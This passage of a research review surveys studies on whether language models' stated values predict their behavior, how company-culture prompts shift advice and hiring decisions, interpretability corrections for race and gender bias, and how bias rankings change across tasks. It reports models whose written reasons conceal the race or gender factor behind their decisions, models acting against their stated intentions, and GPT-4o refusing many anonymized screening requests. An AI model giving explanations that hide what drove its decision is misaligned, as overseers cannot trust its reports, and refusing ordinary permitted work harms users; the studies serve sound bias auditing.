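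Matching questions more closely to behavior, or asking a model to reason first, does not always close the gap between how a model describes itself and how it behaves. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) built scenarios directly from questionnaire statements, yet 25 models' answers to the statements still poorly predicted their behavior in the scenarios. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) compared models' stated values with the dialogue they wrote for 4,941 scenarios, and the mismatch persisted when the models reasoned explicitly.

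In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) examined when questionnaires predict a model's behavior. They tested 11 models on risk-taking, honesty, implicit bias and sycophancy, which is the tendency to go along with others' views. One questionnaire asked about broad personality traits, and the other asked what the model intended to do in the specific task. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the broad traits barely predicted behavior, while the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behavior on every task except implicit bias. That correlation is similar to the one found in people.

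In separate conversations, the link between questionnaire answers and behavior disappeared for sycophancy, which depends heavily on the immediate prompt. Assigning a persona made the questionnaire answers more consistent across conversations but did not make the behavior match them. The culture experiment's broad statements about business ethics are therefore a poor way to predict how an assistant will act in a later conversation. Asking the model what it intends to do when two named suppliers differ in price and emissions would be more likely to predict its behavior.

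The results also varied greatly between models, including two used in the culture experiment. The average correlation was 0.38 for LLaMA 3.3 70B and -0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so Claude tended to do the opposite of what it had said. None of the tasks involved sustainability, but the results give no reason to assume that Claude's near-perfect support for green supply chains would carry over to its decisions.

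### Should an assistant adapt to a company's values?

If a culture prompt changes an assistant's advice, some companies will want that. A company is entitled to its own priorities, and an assistant that ignored them would be less useful. Ontrup and colleagues cite research suggesting that no single culture is best for sustainability, and that a strategy's success depends on how well it suits the culture. In a hierarchical company, an assistant might suggest written standards and regular audits to reduce suppliers' emissions. In an adhocracy, it might suggest a trial project with one supplier. Both companies could achieve the same reduction using methods their staff would accept.

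The case against adaptation is that a company asking for advice may get its own assumptions back. Suppose managers describe their company as competitive and results-driven, and the assistant then tells them that social responsibility will reduce profit. They may take this as independent support for what they already believed, although their description helped to produce it. Employees are even less likely to notice this influence, since they usually cannot see the system prompt. Adaptation can also harm people outside the company. In So's experiment, a profit instruction made models more likely to let an ambiguous safety warning pass.

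An assistant should adapt its answers to a company's culture only on questions that are the company's to decide. A company can choose how much extra to pay for lower emissions, so the assistant's advice on that should reflect the company's culture. But whether one supplier's emissions are lower than another's is a matter of fact, so the assistant should give the same estimate whatever the culture.

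The ethics questionnaire mixes questions of fact with questions of value. Whether responsibility and profit can be compatible is largely a factual question, so it would be worrying if an assistant's advice on it changed with the company's culture. Whether being ethical is the most important thing a firm can do is a question of values, so it is easier to defend some change in the assistant's answer. Even then, a company's values do not justify breaking the law or hiding risks from the public. It may also be unclear whose values they are, since managers and staff can describe the same company differently.

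*Evaluating Intra-firm LLM Alignment Strategies in Business Contexts* (2025) describes alternatives to simply adopting a company's outlook. A supportive assistant reinforces the firm's mission, an adversarial one tests its ideas for weaknesses, and a diverse one brings in the views of different stakeholders. A company could combine these, for example by having a supportive assistant draft a purchasing plan that suits its culture and then having an adversarial one look for costs that the culture makes people overlook. This would help with repeated assumptions only if the second assistant did not receive the same description of the company's values.

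### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

Researchers could separate obedience from the models' own assumptions by changing one part of the culture prompt at a time. The table lists five comparisons. The first four would use every culture type and several wordings of each.

| Comparison | What the model or person receives | What a difference between clan and market would suggest |
|---|---|---|
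| Label only | The role sentence with the culture's name | The name alone brings up associations from training |
| Description without instruction | The role and description, but not the sentence about what responses should reflect | The model adopts the described values without a direct order |
| Placebo | Equally long text with irrelevant details, such as office layout | Added text changes answers whatever it means |
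| Culture implied by documents | Emails, meeting notes and job advertisements, with no culture named | The model infers the culture and adapts to it unprompted |
| Matched human employees | The same questions, put to staff of clan and market companies | The cultures differ in reality, which gives the models a standard |

A placebo has no clan or market version, so researchers would add different irrelevant details at random and measure the gap between the answers. If two descriptions of office layout produced answers 1 point apart on the nine-point scale, a 1.2-point gap between clan and market would mean little.

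Removing the direct instruction from the prompt measures its effect. Suppose a model's ratings are 3 points higher under clan than under market with the full prompt, but only 1 point higher without the instruction. The instruction then accounts for 2 of the 3 points. If a second model's gap stays at 3 points, that gap depends less on the instruction than the first model's does. A difference between models that remains in the label-only version would be harder to dismiss as obedience, because that version doesn't tell them which values to express.

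Researchers should also vary the question. They could ask the model to answer as an employee, to predict what an employee would say, and to advise the company as an outsider. If the culture changes the first two answers but not the third, the model is portraying the employee without letting the role affect its advice. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) uses a related method for moral decisions. The model first judges what is right in a scenario from a third-person view, then has to act in a matching scenario. In a supply chain test, the action could be placing an order.

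The test with documents would be the closest to ordinary use, since a workplace assistant may read many company emails that never use the words "market culture". It is also the hardest to control, because real documents from a competitive company might mention tight budgets or past trouble with a green supplier, and a change in advice could then be a sensible response to those facts. Researchers would have to write documents that differ in tone and priorities but contain the same prices, emissions and delivery times.

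Only a comparison with human answers can show whether a model portrays a culture accurately. Researchers could use the framework's 100-point questionnaire to find companies with a strong clan or market culture, then give their employees the same statements and supplier choices as the models. They could follow the methods of Huang and colleagues, who gave the same people both the questionnaire and the dilemmas, repeated some dilemmas to check consistency, and excluded the 8 of 55 participants who failed attention checks. Huang and colleagues calculated that 43 people were enough for their study, but a study of company culture would need employees from many companies of each type, because 43 people from one firm would mostly reflect that firm.

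## Does a company culture description change whom a model selects for interview?

Hiring prompts that include a description of the company's culture have led models to favor one race or gender among otherwise identical candidates. The standard for judging this gap between groups is equal treatment. The most direct evidence comes from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Its culture descriptions always came with a company name, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect was due to culture.

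### Identical résumés, with and without a company

Karvonen and Marks used about 110 to 120 real résumés from the IT sector. They gave each one a name and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman. The model acted as a screening agent and answered only "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the candidate should get an interview.

Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another warned of legal consequences and prohibited both discriminating against historically disadvantaged groups and favoring them. A third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the longest explained over several paragraphs why only job-relevant evidence should count.

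The simple version of the prompt did not describe the employer. The realistic version named a company hiring for mid-level technology jobs and added text from its public careers page. Meta's page, for example, praised speed, risk-taking and "high impact, high performance and high reward".

The table averages results over the four instructions. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means the model accepted more Black candidates than White ones, or more women than men.

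| Model | Race gap, simple | Race gap, Meta | Gender gap, Meta | Accepted, simple | Accepted, Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 6.8 | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma-3 12B | -0.7 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 86% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 4.9 | 84% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 75% | 59% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 93% | 83% |
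| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 95% | 80% |

The race gap grew in all seven models and always favored Black candidates. The gender gaps were mostly smaller and favored women. The researchers' error bars for these gaps are too narrow, because their calculation treats the four instructions as independent experiments even though all four used the same résumés.

### Stricter screening explains part of the gap

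Acceptance rates, shown in the last two columns of the table, may partly explain why the gaps grew. In the simple setting, the models accepted most candidates, which left little room for a difference between groups. Adding Meta's text made every model stricter, and the two models that still accepted about 80 percent of candidates had the smallest race gaps.

Log odds partly adjust for this crowding near 100 percent. On that scale, Mistral Small's race gap still nearly triples, from 0.17 to 0.49, so crowding does not explain the whole increase. Gemma-2's gap barely changes, from 0.10 to 0.13.

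Asking for reasons also changed how strict Gemini was, and its race gap changed too. When Karvonen and Marks kept Meta's text but asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer, Gemini accepted 87 percent of candidates instead of 49 percent, and its race gap fell from 8.4 points to 0.2. They then added a rule to accept only candidates in about the top 10 percent. Gemini's acceptance rate fell to 47 percent, and its gap rose to 7.2 points.

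GPT-4o fits this pattern less well. Reasoning reduced its race gap from 6.6 to 3.8 points, and the selection rule raised it only to 4.6, although the model accepted just 20 percent of candidates with the rule. The paper describes the gap with reasoning as unmeasurable, but GPT-4o favored Black candidates by 2.7 to 5.4 points under all four instructions.

The Claude results do not isolate the effect of reasoning because the researchers switched models. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly every candidate under the selection rule, so they used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet whenever they asked for reasoning. The older model's race gap rose from 2.7 to 7.7 points when they added the rule.

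### The culture text came with a company name

Karvonen and Marks thought Meta's language about diversity might be causing the gaps. To test this, they deleted everything from the heading "Accessibility and engagement at Meta" to the end of the page. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still favored Black candidates and women about as much as before.

The deleted section therefore can't be the main cause. But the remaining text still included an instruction to "serve everyone" and a claim that Meta's tools "level the playing field". It also included the company's name and its three West Coast locations, which a model might associate with diversity policies regardless of the rest of the text.

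The other two companies don't settle the question. The prompt for Palantir, a data analysis company, described a job in Texas and produced gaps in the same direction, but its culture text opens by asking for people with a wide range of backgrounds. The General Motors prompt produced a gap without giving a location, so a location is not necessary. But its text includes the heading "Be Inclusive", and the reported results also used the selection rule.

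No reported condition includes the company name without the culture text, or the culture text without the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) allows an indirect comparison because it gave 14 models real job postings with the firm's name and location but no culture description. Gemini 2.5 Flash favored Black names by only 0.4 points there, compared with 8.4 points when Karvonen and Marks used Meta's text. This weakly suggests that a name and a location may not be enough to produce a large gap, but the studies also used different résumés, jobs and instructions.

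Which model has the larger race gap may also depend on the company. With Meta's text, Gemma-3 27B had a larger gap than Gemma-2 27B (3.8 points against 2.1). With General Motors' text and the selection rule, it had a smaller one (2.5 against 5.3). However, the selection rule could explain this reversal instead of the company, and the researchers did not test for a three-way interaction between race, model and context.

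### Job postings with different values

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) came closer to isolating culture by changing the wording of job postings without naming a company. It tested six small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some postings used "agentic" language about competition and dominance, while others used "communal" language about cooperation and support. The two styles resemble the market and clan prompts, and one agentic posting describes the culture as "hierarchical and performance-driven".

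The models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. The prompts stated only the candidate's gender and that the person was looking for work. For communal postings, women's average score was 7.53, which was 0.42 points higher than men's 7.11. For agentic postings, women's average was 6.72, which was 0.13 points lower than men's 6.85.

The drop was statistically significant for women but not for men, which does not show that the two drops differ. The job titles also changed with the wording, for example from "Patient Care Coordinator" to "Senior Sales Strategist". When the researchers removed the titles, the drops were 0.69 for women and 0.28 for men, so the descriptions alone produced nearly the same pattern.

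For race, the researchers wrote pairs of postings with the same job title. In each pair, one posting used inclusive language about equal opportunity, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which can be code for excluding people of a different race or class. The table shows the average recommendation scores.

| Candidate | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
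| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |

White candidates had the lowest average under both wordings. The "cultural fit" wording mostly removed a lead that the other groups had under inclusive wording, though Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe these drops as a penalty on non-White candidates.

The average does not show how much the models differed. Under the "cultural fit" wording, Mistral 7B scored non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones, and it was the only model to show this pattern clearly. Under inclusive wording, Gemma 3 scored non-White candidates as much as 2.03 points above White ones. Which group scores higher may therefore depend on both the model and the wording of the posting. Each model was tested on only 20 postings of each kind, so the figures for individual models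 are less certain than the averages.

These scores measure how strongly a model recommends a job to a candidate, not whether it would select that candidate for interview. A lower score for a Black candidate on a "cultural fit" job might reflect a risk that the employer would treat that person badly, which could make it sensible advice. A recruiter who used the same score to choose whom to contact would still exclude more Black candidates. The effects may also be smaller with full résumés, since these models were given almost nothing except the posting and the candidate's race or gender.

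### The models' reasons rarely revealed the gap

A company may not be able to catch biased decisions by reading the model's explanations. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for words about race and gender and also had GPT-4o review them. They found no mention of race or gender, even where the decisions showed a significant gap. They also found none in Claude Sonnet 4's longer reasoning on 63 résumés for which the decision changed with the candidate's race or gender.

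In one example, Claude accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams, saying the candidate's government technology skills were "transferable". It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, citing the candidate's government background and lack of experience at modern technology companies. Each explanation would look reasonable to someone who hadn't seen the other.

Other models sometimes mention the trait. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the same collection of résumés, paired with job descriptions. They looked for traits that affected a model's decisions but that it cited in no more than 30 percent of the decisions that changed. By this measure, they found hidden gaps of about 3 to 5 points in favor of women and Black candidates.

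In many other cases, the models mentioned race or gender too often for the gap to count as hidden. The researchers counted even a remark that the trait was "not a factor", so a mention is not necessarily an admission of bias. Karvonen and Marks found that models never mentioned these traits, but that does not hold for every model and prompt. Comparing decisions on paired résumés is a much more reliable check for bias than reading the models' stated reasons.

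### Instructions and anonymous résumés

All of the gaps Karvonen and Marks found with company text appeared despite an instruction against bias. Which instruction worked better depended on the model. For Mistral Small, the one that explicitly ruled out favoring disadvantaged groups worked best, leaving a race gap of 4.1 points, compared with 13 to 15 under the other three. For Gemini, the same instruction left a gap of 10.8 points, while the brief legal reminder left 6.2.

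In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) told several older models to uphold "our company values of diversity, equity, and inclusion", but this did not consistently reduce gender gaps either. Most of the models were more willing to hire women but offered them less pay.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling models to ignore names and gender would reduce gender differences in scores in a Japanese setting. Five models scored 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names, for jobs at invented finance and healthcare companies. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. The instruction reduced this gap to 0.14, which was not a significant change.

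Removing the names eliminated the gap because it made the male and female versions of each prompt identical. But it also led GPT-4o to refuse 42 percent of the requests in which a privacy filter had replaced the name with a placeholder.

Real résumés contain clues to race other than names. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from their résumés and added membership in a college alumni group. With Meta's text in the prompt, Mistral Small and Gemma-3 12B each favored members from two historically Black colleges over members from Georgetown and Emory by 7.6 points. The colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, so race may not explain the whole difference.

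### Correcting bias inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove information about race and gender from the model's internal calculations. As a model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers called an activation. They separately averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for similar texts about White people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in the space of activations that roughly corresponds to race. They found a direction for gender the same way.

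They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

v′ = v - (v·u - b)u.

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), v·u is the activation's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint. If one group averages 3 along the race direction and the other averages 1, the midpoint is 2. The correction sets every candidate's position to 2 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers applied the correction at every layer of the model, for both race and gender.

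The correction worked much better than the instructions. Averaged over the four instructions, the gaps in the four open models were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The correction also reduced the gaps caused by college names, even though the researchers had found the directions in separate, artificial texts. Results for single instructions were less consistent. For example, Gemma-3 12B still favored women by 5.4 points under the instruction about hidden assumptions.

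The correction lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 3.7 percentage points for Gemma-3 12B and by 0.1 to 1.1 points for the other three models. It also changed how many candidates the models accepted. With Meta's text, Gemma-3 12B went from accepting 48 percent of White and 59 percent of Black candidates to accepting about 67 percent of both, while Mistral Small went from 34 and 46 percent to about 33 percent of both. An employer would therefore need to check the model's hiring threshold as well as whether it treats the groups equally. The method also requires access to the model's internal calculations, so a company that uses a closed model through an online service cannot apply it.

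### Do the studies agree on who benefits?

When names show race or gender, most recent studies find that models favor Black candidates and women or show no clear gap. Gao and colleagues tested 13 models released since 2024, and none significantly favored White candidates or men. LLaMA 3.1 8B had the largest race gap, 3.0 points in favor of Black candidates, and Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap, 5.8 points in favor of women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no detectable race or gender gap.

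GPT-3.5 Turbo favored White candidates by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. It was the only older model in the study, so this result is weak evidence for the reversal between generations of models that Gao and colleagues describe. Earlier results also depended on the task. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024), An, Acquaye and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and four other early models write emails accepting or rejecting applicants. GPT-3.5 accepted women more often than men within each racial group, the opposite of its gender gap in the later study.

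The Japanese results match the recent pattern for gender, but the size of the gap varied by model. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest standardized gaps in favor of women (0.38 and 0.34), while LLaMA 3.3 70B had no significant gap (0.07). LLaMA did significantly favor women in Gao and colleagues' American study, so the same model can give different results in different settings. The models in the Japanese study also rated women higher on "Japanese Workplace Cultural Fit", although men hold most management positions in Japan, so asking about a particular culture did not make the models reproduce its traditional preferences.

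Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, a study set in Singapore. They took 100 artificial résumés without names and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a gender and one of four ethnic groups. When 18 models scored the résumés, those suggesting Chinese men most often came top and those suggesting Malay women did worst. Within each ethnic group, résumés suggesting men ranked above those suggesting women.

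The order was fairly consistent across models, with Kendall's W between 0.42 and 0.73 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Asking for reasons had a less consistent effect. It reduced the disparity between groups in some models and increased it in others, and the average disparity rose slightly.

Part of the gender difference in Singapore may come from what the hobbies suggest about skills. A robotics club could make a candidate look better qualified for a technical job than baking would. Tan and colleagues found that the groups ranked in a similar order in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When they varied only the stated languages, all four models they tried chose the Chinese-associated version most often, although none of the jobs required a particular language. A company that tests its screening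 model only by changing names could therefore conclude that the model favors women and miss a disadvantage for women whose résumés reveal their gender in other ways.

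## Do differences between models hold when the task changes?

A company might compare models on a bias test, choose the one with the best score, and use it to write job advertisements or advise on suppliers. This makes sense only if the model that looks least biased on the test is also least biased on those tasks. The hiring studies give reason to doubt this, because the group that models favored could depend on whether names or hobbies revealed a candidate's gender.

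### Abstract tests and realistic writing

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) checked whether abstract bias tests predict bias in realistic use. They looked at gender stereotypes about 40 occupations in seven models that are now long out of date (three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM).

The abstract tests used isolated snippets of text. In one, the model read "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and had to work out who "he" was. The researchers repeated the question with "she". In another, the model received a fragment such as "accountant is", and the researchers compared how likely male and female words were to come next. For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary software users, and short paragraphs for people learning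 English. The researchers called these RUTEd evaluations, for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects".

They measured bias in three ways. The stereotype score measures how far a model's answers follow the usual gender of each occupation. Skew measures whether the model favors men or women overall. Neutrality is the average distance from an even split within each occupation, in either direction. A model that made every nurse a woman and every engineer a man could have no skew and still get the worst possible neutrality score.

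Among the Llama 2 models, the middle size (13 billion parameters) looked least biased on all three measures in the abstract tests. In the realistic tasks, it was least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected on average from picking one of the three sizes at random. Those two were neutrality in the paragraphs for English learners and skew in the bedtime stories. The Flan-PaLM results were similar. Results also differed from one realistic task to another, so testing a model on bedtime stories would have revealed little about bias in the user profiles it wrote.

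Nine comparisons among three models are too few to rule out a weak link between abstract and realistic tests. The tests differed in measurement as well as realism, since the researchers read probabilities directly in the abstract tests and counted pronouns in long texts in the realistic ones.

*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) kept more of the test constant by giving eight recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same 200 stereotype statements in four question formats modeled on existing benchmarks. In nine of the 28 pairs of models, which model scored higher depended on the format. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because with 200 statements the gap between two models' scores can have a standard error of up to about 5 percentage points.

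Rewording a question had less effect on the ranking of models. Across five equivalent wordings, the models changed their answers to 17.1 percent of the statements, but their order stayed mostly the same. Some of those changes were random, since 6.3 percent of answers changed even when the researchers sent an identical prompt three times, compared with 10.5 percent across three wordings.

Gan and colleagues also simulated small bias tests by drawing 200 responses per model from their data. When all 200 came from a single prompt template, 20.6 percent of the pairs of models were in a different order than in the average over all 18 conditions. When the 200 responses came from templates and statements picked at random, only 4.8 percent were. A test with a single template may describe its own condition well, but it gives a poor estimate of how models compare in general.

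The scoring method can change the ranking too. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) ranked five models on nationality bias with three methods. Llama 3.1 8B came last on a question-answering benchmark but second when another language model judged its answers, partly because it often declined to answer. For example, when asked who was a rude guest in a story about a British friend who had been rude at a party, it replied "Not answerable", which the benchmark marked as wrong. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was also one of the five models tested. It may have favored the 8B model because both come from the same family.

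### Country preferences in five writing tasks

Trhlik and colleagues varied the task and collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, partly to check an earlier audit by Kerche and colleagues. Kerche and colleagues had found that GPT-4o-mini consistently favored Global North countries, and they had treated this as a built-in feature of such models.

The tasks were to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script. A neutral prompt asked the model to choose between two countries without any task. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens (pieces of text) before it answered. Four of the six questions were matters of taste, such as which country has cooler people or a more interesting culture. The other two, on democracy and life expectancy, had more objective answers.

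Across the five models, changing the task significantly changed the choices in 111 of 300 comparisons (37 percent). The share was 40 percent for questions of taste and 31 percent for more objective ones. To test whether smaller changes had a similar effect, the researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with reworded prompts and different temperature settings.

| What changed for Llama 3.3 70B | Significant comparisons | Share |
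|---|---|---|
| Writing task | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Wording of the prompt | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

The 5 percent for temperature is what chance alone would produce. The task clearly mattered more than the wording, but the wording changes were small, such as "composing" a Reddit post instead of "writing" one. Rewriting a whole description of a company could matter more.

The repeated experiments also make it less certain that Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 33 significant results out of 60, is the most sensitive of the five models. Llama 3.3 70B's count rose from 22 to 31 with the reworded prompts and to 41 when it had to answer without reasoning, partly because its choices were then more consistent. Other models might have ranked above Claude under a different setup.

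#### A shared shift between North and South

On questions of taste, the gap between the average ranks of Northern and Southern countries varied by 1.9 positions across the five contexts, averaged over the models. Llama 3.3 70B ranked Northern countries an average of 2.68 positions higher than Southern ones under the neutral prompt, 2.61 in a news article, 2.21 in both a Reddit post and a school essay, and 0.67 in a vlog.

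On the more objective questions, the average gap differed by only 0.4 positions across contexts, but this measure had little room to vary. With seven Northern and eight Southern countries, the gap reaches its maximum of 7.5 positions when every Northern country ranks above every Southern one. Llama 3.3 70B had this maximum gap in all five contexts. Its choices on these questions could still change significantly, because countries could trade places within the North or South without affecting the gap.

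All five models leaned further south than their own average when writing a vlog, and further north under the neutral prompt. But Mistral Small 4, Qwen3 and Claude leaned towards the South on questions of taste, while Llama 3.3 70B leaned towards the North in every context. These differences will hold if changing the task shifts all models by similar amounts. Trhlik and colleagues show that the models shifted in the same direction, but did not test whether they shifted by the same amount.

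### Broad priorities were more stable than trade-offs

In a second experiment, the same models chose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 50, such as a nuclear war, receiving a dollar, and preventing a death in South Asia. Here the order hardly depended on the task. The rank correlation between two contexts averaged 0.96, where 1 means an identical order.

This stability comes partly from the list of outcomes, since any context would presumably rank a cure for Alzheimer's disease above a nuclear war. Among the outcomes about human life, the average correlation was lower, at 0.88. Averaged over the models, about 61 percent of individual outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. For example, when writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing an AI system from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region, for six of seven regions.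 It did so for two regions when writing a vlog and for none in the other contexts.

The trade-offs between outcomes shifted more than the ranking of outcomes. The researchers gave each outcome a score based on how often the model preferred it, with "no change" fixed at zero. Dividing one score by another gives an exchange rate, such as how much money is worth one life. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. This ratio was largest for Claude (3.68) and smallest for Llama 3.1 8B (1.69).

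These ratios somewhat overstate the effect of the task. Each one divides the largest of five estimates by the smallest, so random error would push it above 1 even if the task had no effect. Reasoning may also have amplified the differences. When Qwen3 had to answer without reasoning, its typical ratio fell from 2.33 to 1.36.

A culture prompt could likewise change a model's trade-offs without changing its broad priorities. For example, a model might rate lower emissions as good under every culture, but accept a 10 percent higher price for them under one and only a 4 percent higher price under another.

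### Place, year, style and observer

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Contextual StereoSet*, varied the social setting of a question instead of the task. They started from StereoSet, an older benchmark in which a model chooses between a stereotype, its opposite and an unrelated option. They kept the options the same and added an opening that varied four things:

- the country in which the scene takes place
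- the year, from 1990 to 2030
- the style, such as gossip or a direct statement
- the observer, who is either like or unlike the person the prompt describes.

The full grid had 360 contexts, combining 12 countries, five years, three styles and two observers. Six models answered 50 items in each context. Eight models completed a version with only 72 contexts and two baselines, but 4,229 items. Two models took part in both versions, so the list of completed runs contains 12 different names, although the paper counts 13 models.

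A Context Sensitivity Fingerprint summarizes each model with two kinds of number for each of the four features. A contrast is the average change in how often the model picks the stereotype, for example when the prompt is set in 1990 rather than 2030. Dispersion is how much the rate for a single item typically varies, in either direction. The two can differ greatly. In the cheaper version, changing the observer shifted Grok 4.1's average by less than 1 point on one type of item, but its dispersion was 8.8 points, so many items must have moved in opposite directions and canceled out.

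The table shows the contrasts from the full grid, in percentage points. An asterisk marks the statistically significant ones.

| Model | Gossip minus direct | Unlike minus like observer | 1990 minus 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | +4.0* | +1.8 | +3.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +4.1* | +0.1 | +5.1* |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +3.1* | +13.3* | +6.4* |
| Gemini Flash Lite | +7.0* | +3.0 | +9.1* |
| Grok 4.1 | +1.0 | +11.7* | +2.6 |
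| Qwen3 235B | +4.8* | +3.2* | +4.9* |

#### The effect of the year

Every model picked more stereotypes when the scene took place in 1990 than in 2030. According to the abstract, the increase was significant in all models tested, but in the full grid it was significant in only four of six. In the cheaper version, which covers Grok but not ERNIE, it was significant for all eight models.

The asterisks alone are a poor guide to whether the year affects a model's answers. Grok's year effect was +2.6 points in both versions on the same type of item, but it was significant only with 1,847 items, not with 50. The missing asterisks in the full grid may therefore reflect the small number of items rather than the absence of a year effect.

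A model that picks more stereotypes when the prompt is set in 1990 is not necessarily biased. The prompt asked which option "most people would consider typical", so if people held more stereotypes in 1990, the model has described the period correctly. The same problem arises when a model answers as an employee of a competitive company. In both cases, only human answers could show whether the model is biased or is describing people accurately.

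#### The effect of the observer

The observer effect differed much more between models, from +0.1 points for Claude Haiku to +13.3 for DeepSeek (+0.001 and +0.133 on the paper's scale). Basu and Chakraborty tested each model separately but did not test this difference. They could test it with their existing data by subtracting Claude Haiku's observer effect from DeepSeek's for each item, then checking whether the average difference is too large to be due to chance.

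The gap between DeepSeek and Claude Haiku is so large that such a test would probably confirm it for these 50 items, but the gap may not hold for other items. Grok's observer effect was +11.7 points in the full grid but -0.7 in the cheaper version, which used the same type of item. Either the 50 items were unusual or the effect depended on details of the grid. The cheaper version did not include DeepSeek, so we don't know whether its effect would have held there.

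#### The effect of gossip

The gossip results give the clearest evidence that a context effect depends on the model. In the cheaper version, on items with a missing word or phrase, gossip significantly raised the share of stereotypes for Claude Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok and MiMo V2 Flash, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. It significantly lowered the share for Mistral 7B and both Llama models, by 1.5 to 2.6 points. Comparing significance labels usually tells us little about whether two models differ, but opposite significant effects are an exception, because an effect reliably above zero can't equal one reliably below it.

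These opposite effects are small, however, and according to the paper, changes of less than 2 points may not matter in practice. So although the interaction is statistically convincing, it gives a company little reason to prefer one model over another.

#### Sensitivity is not a single trait

Llama 3.1 8B had the fewest significant changes in the country experiment and the smallest shifts in exchange rates, but in the smaller version of Contextual StereoSet, changing the country moved its answers more than those of any other model. Its dispersion was about 14 points, compared with 5 to 7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A company therefore can't assume that if a model's answers change little across writing tasks, they will also change little across countries or company cultures.

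### The neutral prompt is a context too

Trhlik and colleagues argue against treating a model's answer to a bare question as its real view and any other answer as a distortion, as researchers often do. Under their neutral prompt, all five models leaned further toward the North than their own average, so an audit that uses only such prompts would make them look more favorable to the North than they usually are. In the experiment with 50 outcomes, only Reddit's ranking differed more from the others than the neutral one did. The models' reasoning under the neutral prompt was also in formal prose, with more hedging than in any other context.

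How unusual the neutral prompt is depends on what researchers measure. Llama 3.3 70B's geographic leaning was almost the same under the neutral prompt as in a news article, and the vlog was the outlier. In another experiment, nine models wrote essays, posts and scripts on 100 topics, and software scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. The ranking of the models under the neutral prompt resembled their rankings in other contexts about as closely as any context's ranking did, with an average correlation of 0.65. The vlog was again the exception, at 0.36.

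Plausible neutral prompts may also give different results. Basu and Chakraborty used two baselines, the original StereoSet item and a version of their own prompt without a place or year. On one type of item, Llama 3.1 8B picked the stereotype 6.3 points less often in the full contexts than in the original, and 16.6 points less often than in the version without a place or year. The two baselines therefore differed by about 10 points, more than most of the context effects in the study.

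The answers that Ontrup and colleagues collected without assigning a role also come from one particular context. They are useful for comparison, but a company should not assume they show what a model would recommend when it is given a specific task.

### Which studies test the interaction?

Most of these studies describe different patterns in different models without testing whether context affects one model more than another. Lum and colleagues compare which model ranks first in each task, Gan and colleagues count reversals, and Basu and Chakraborty test each model separately.

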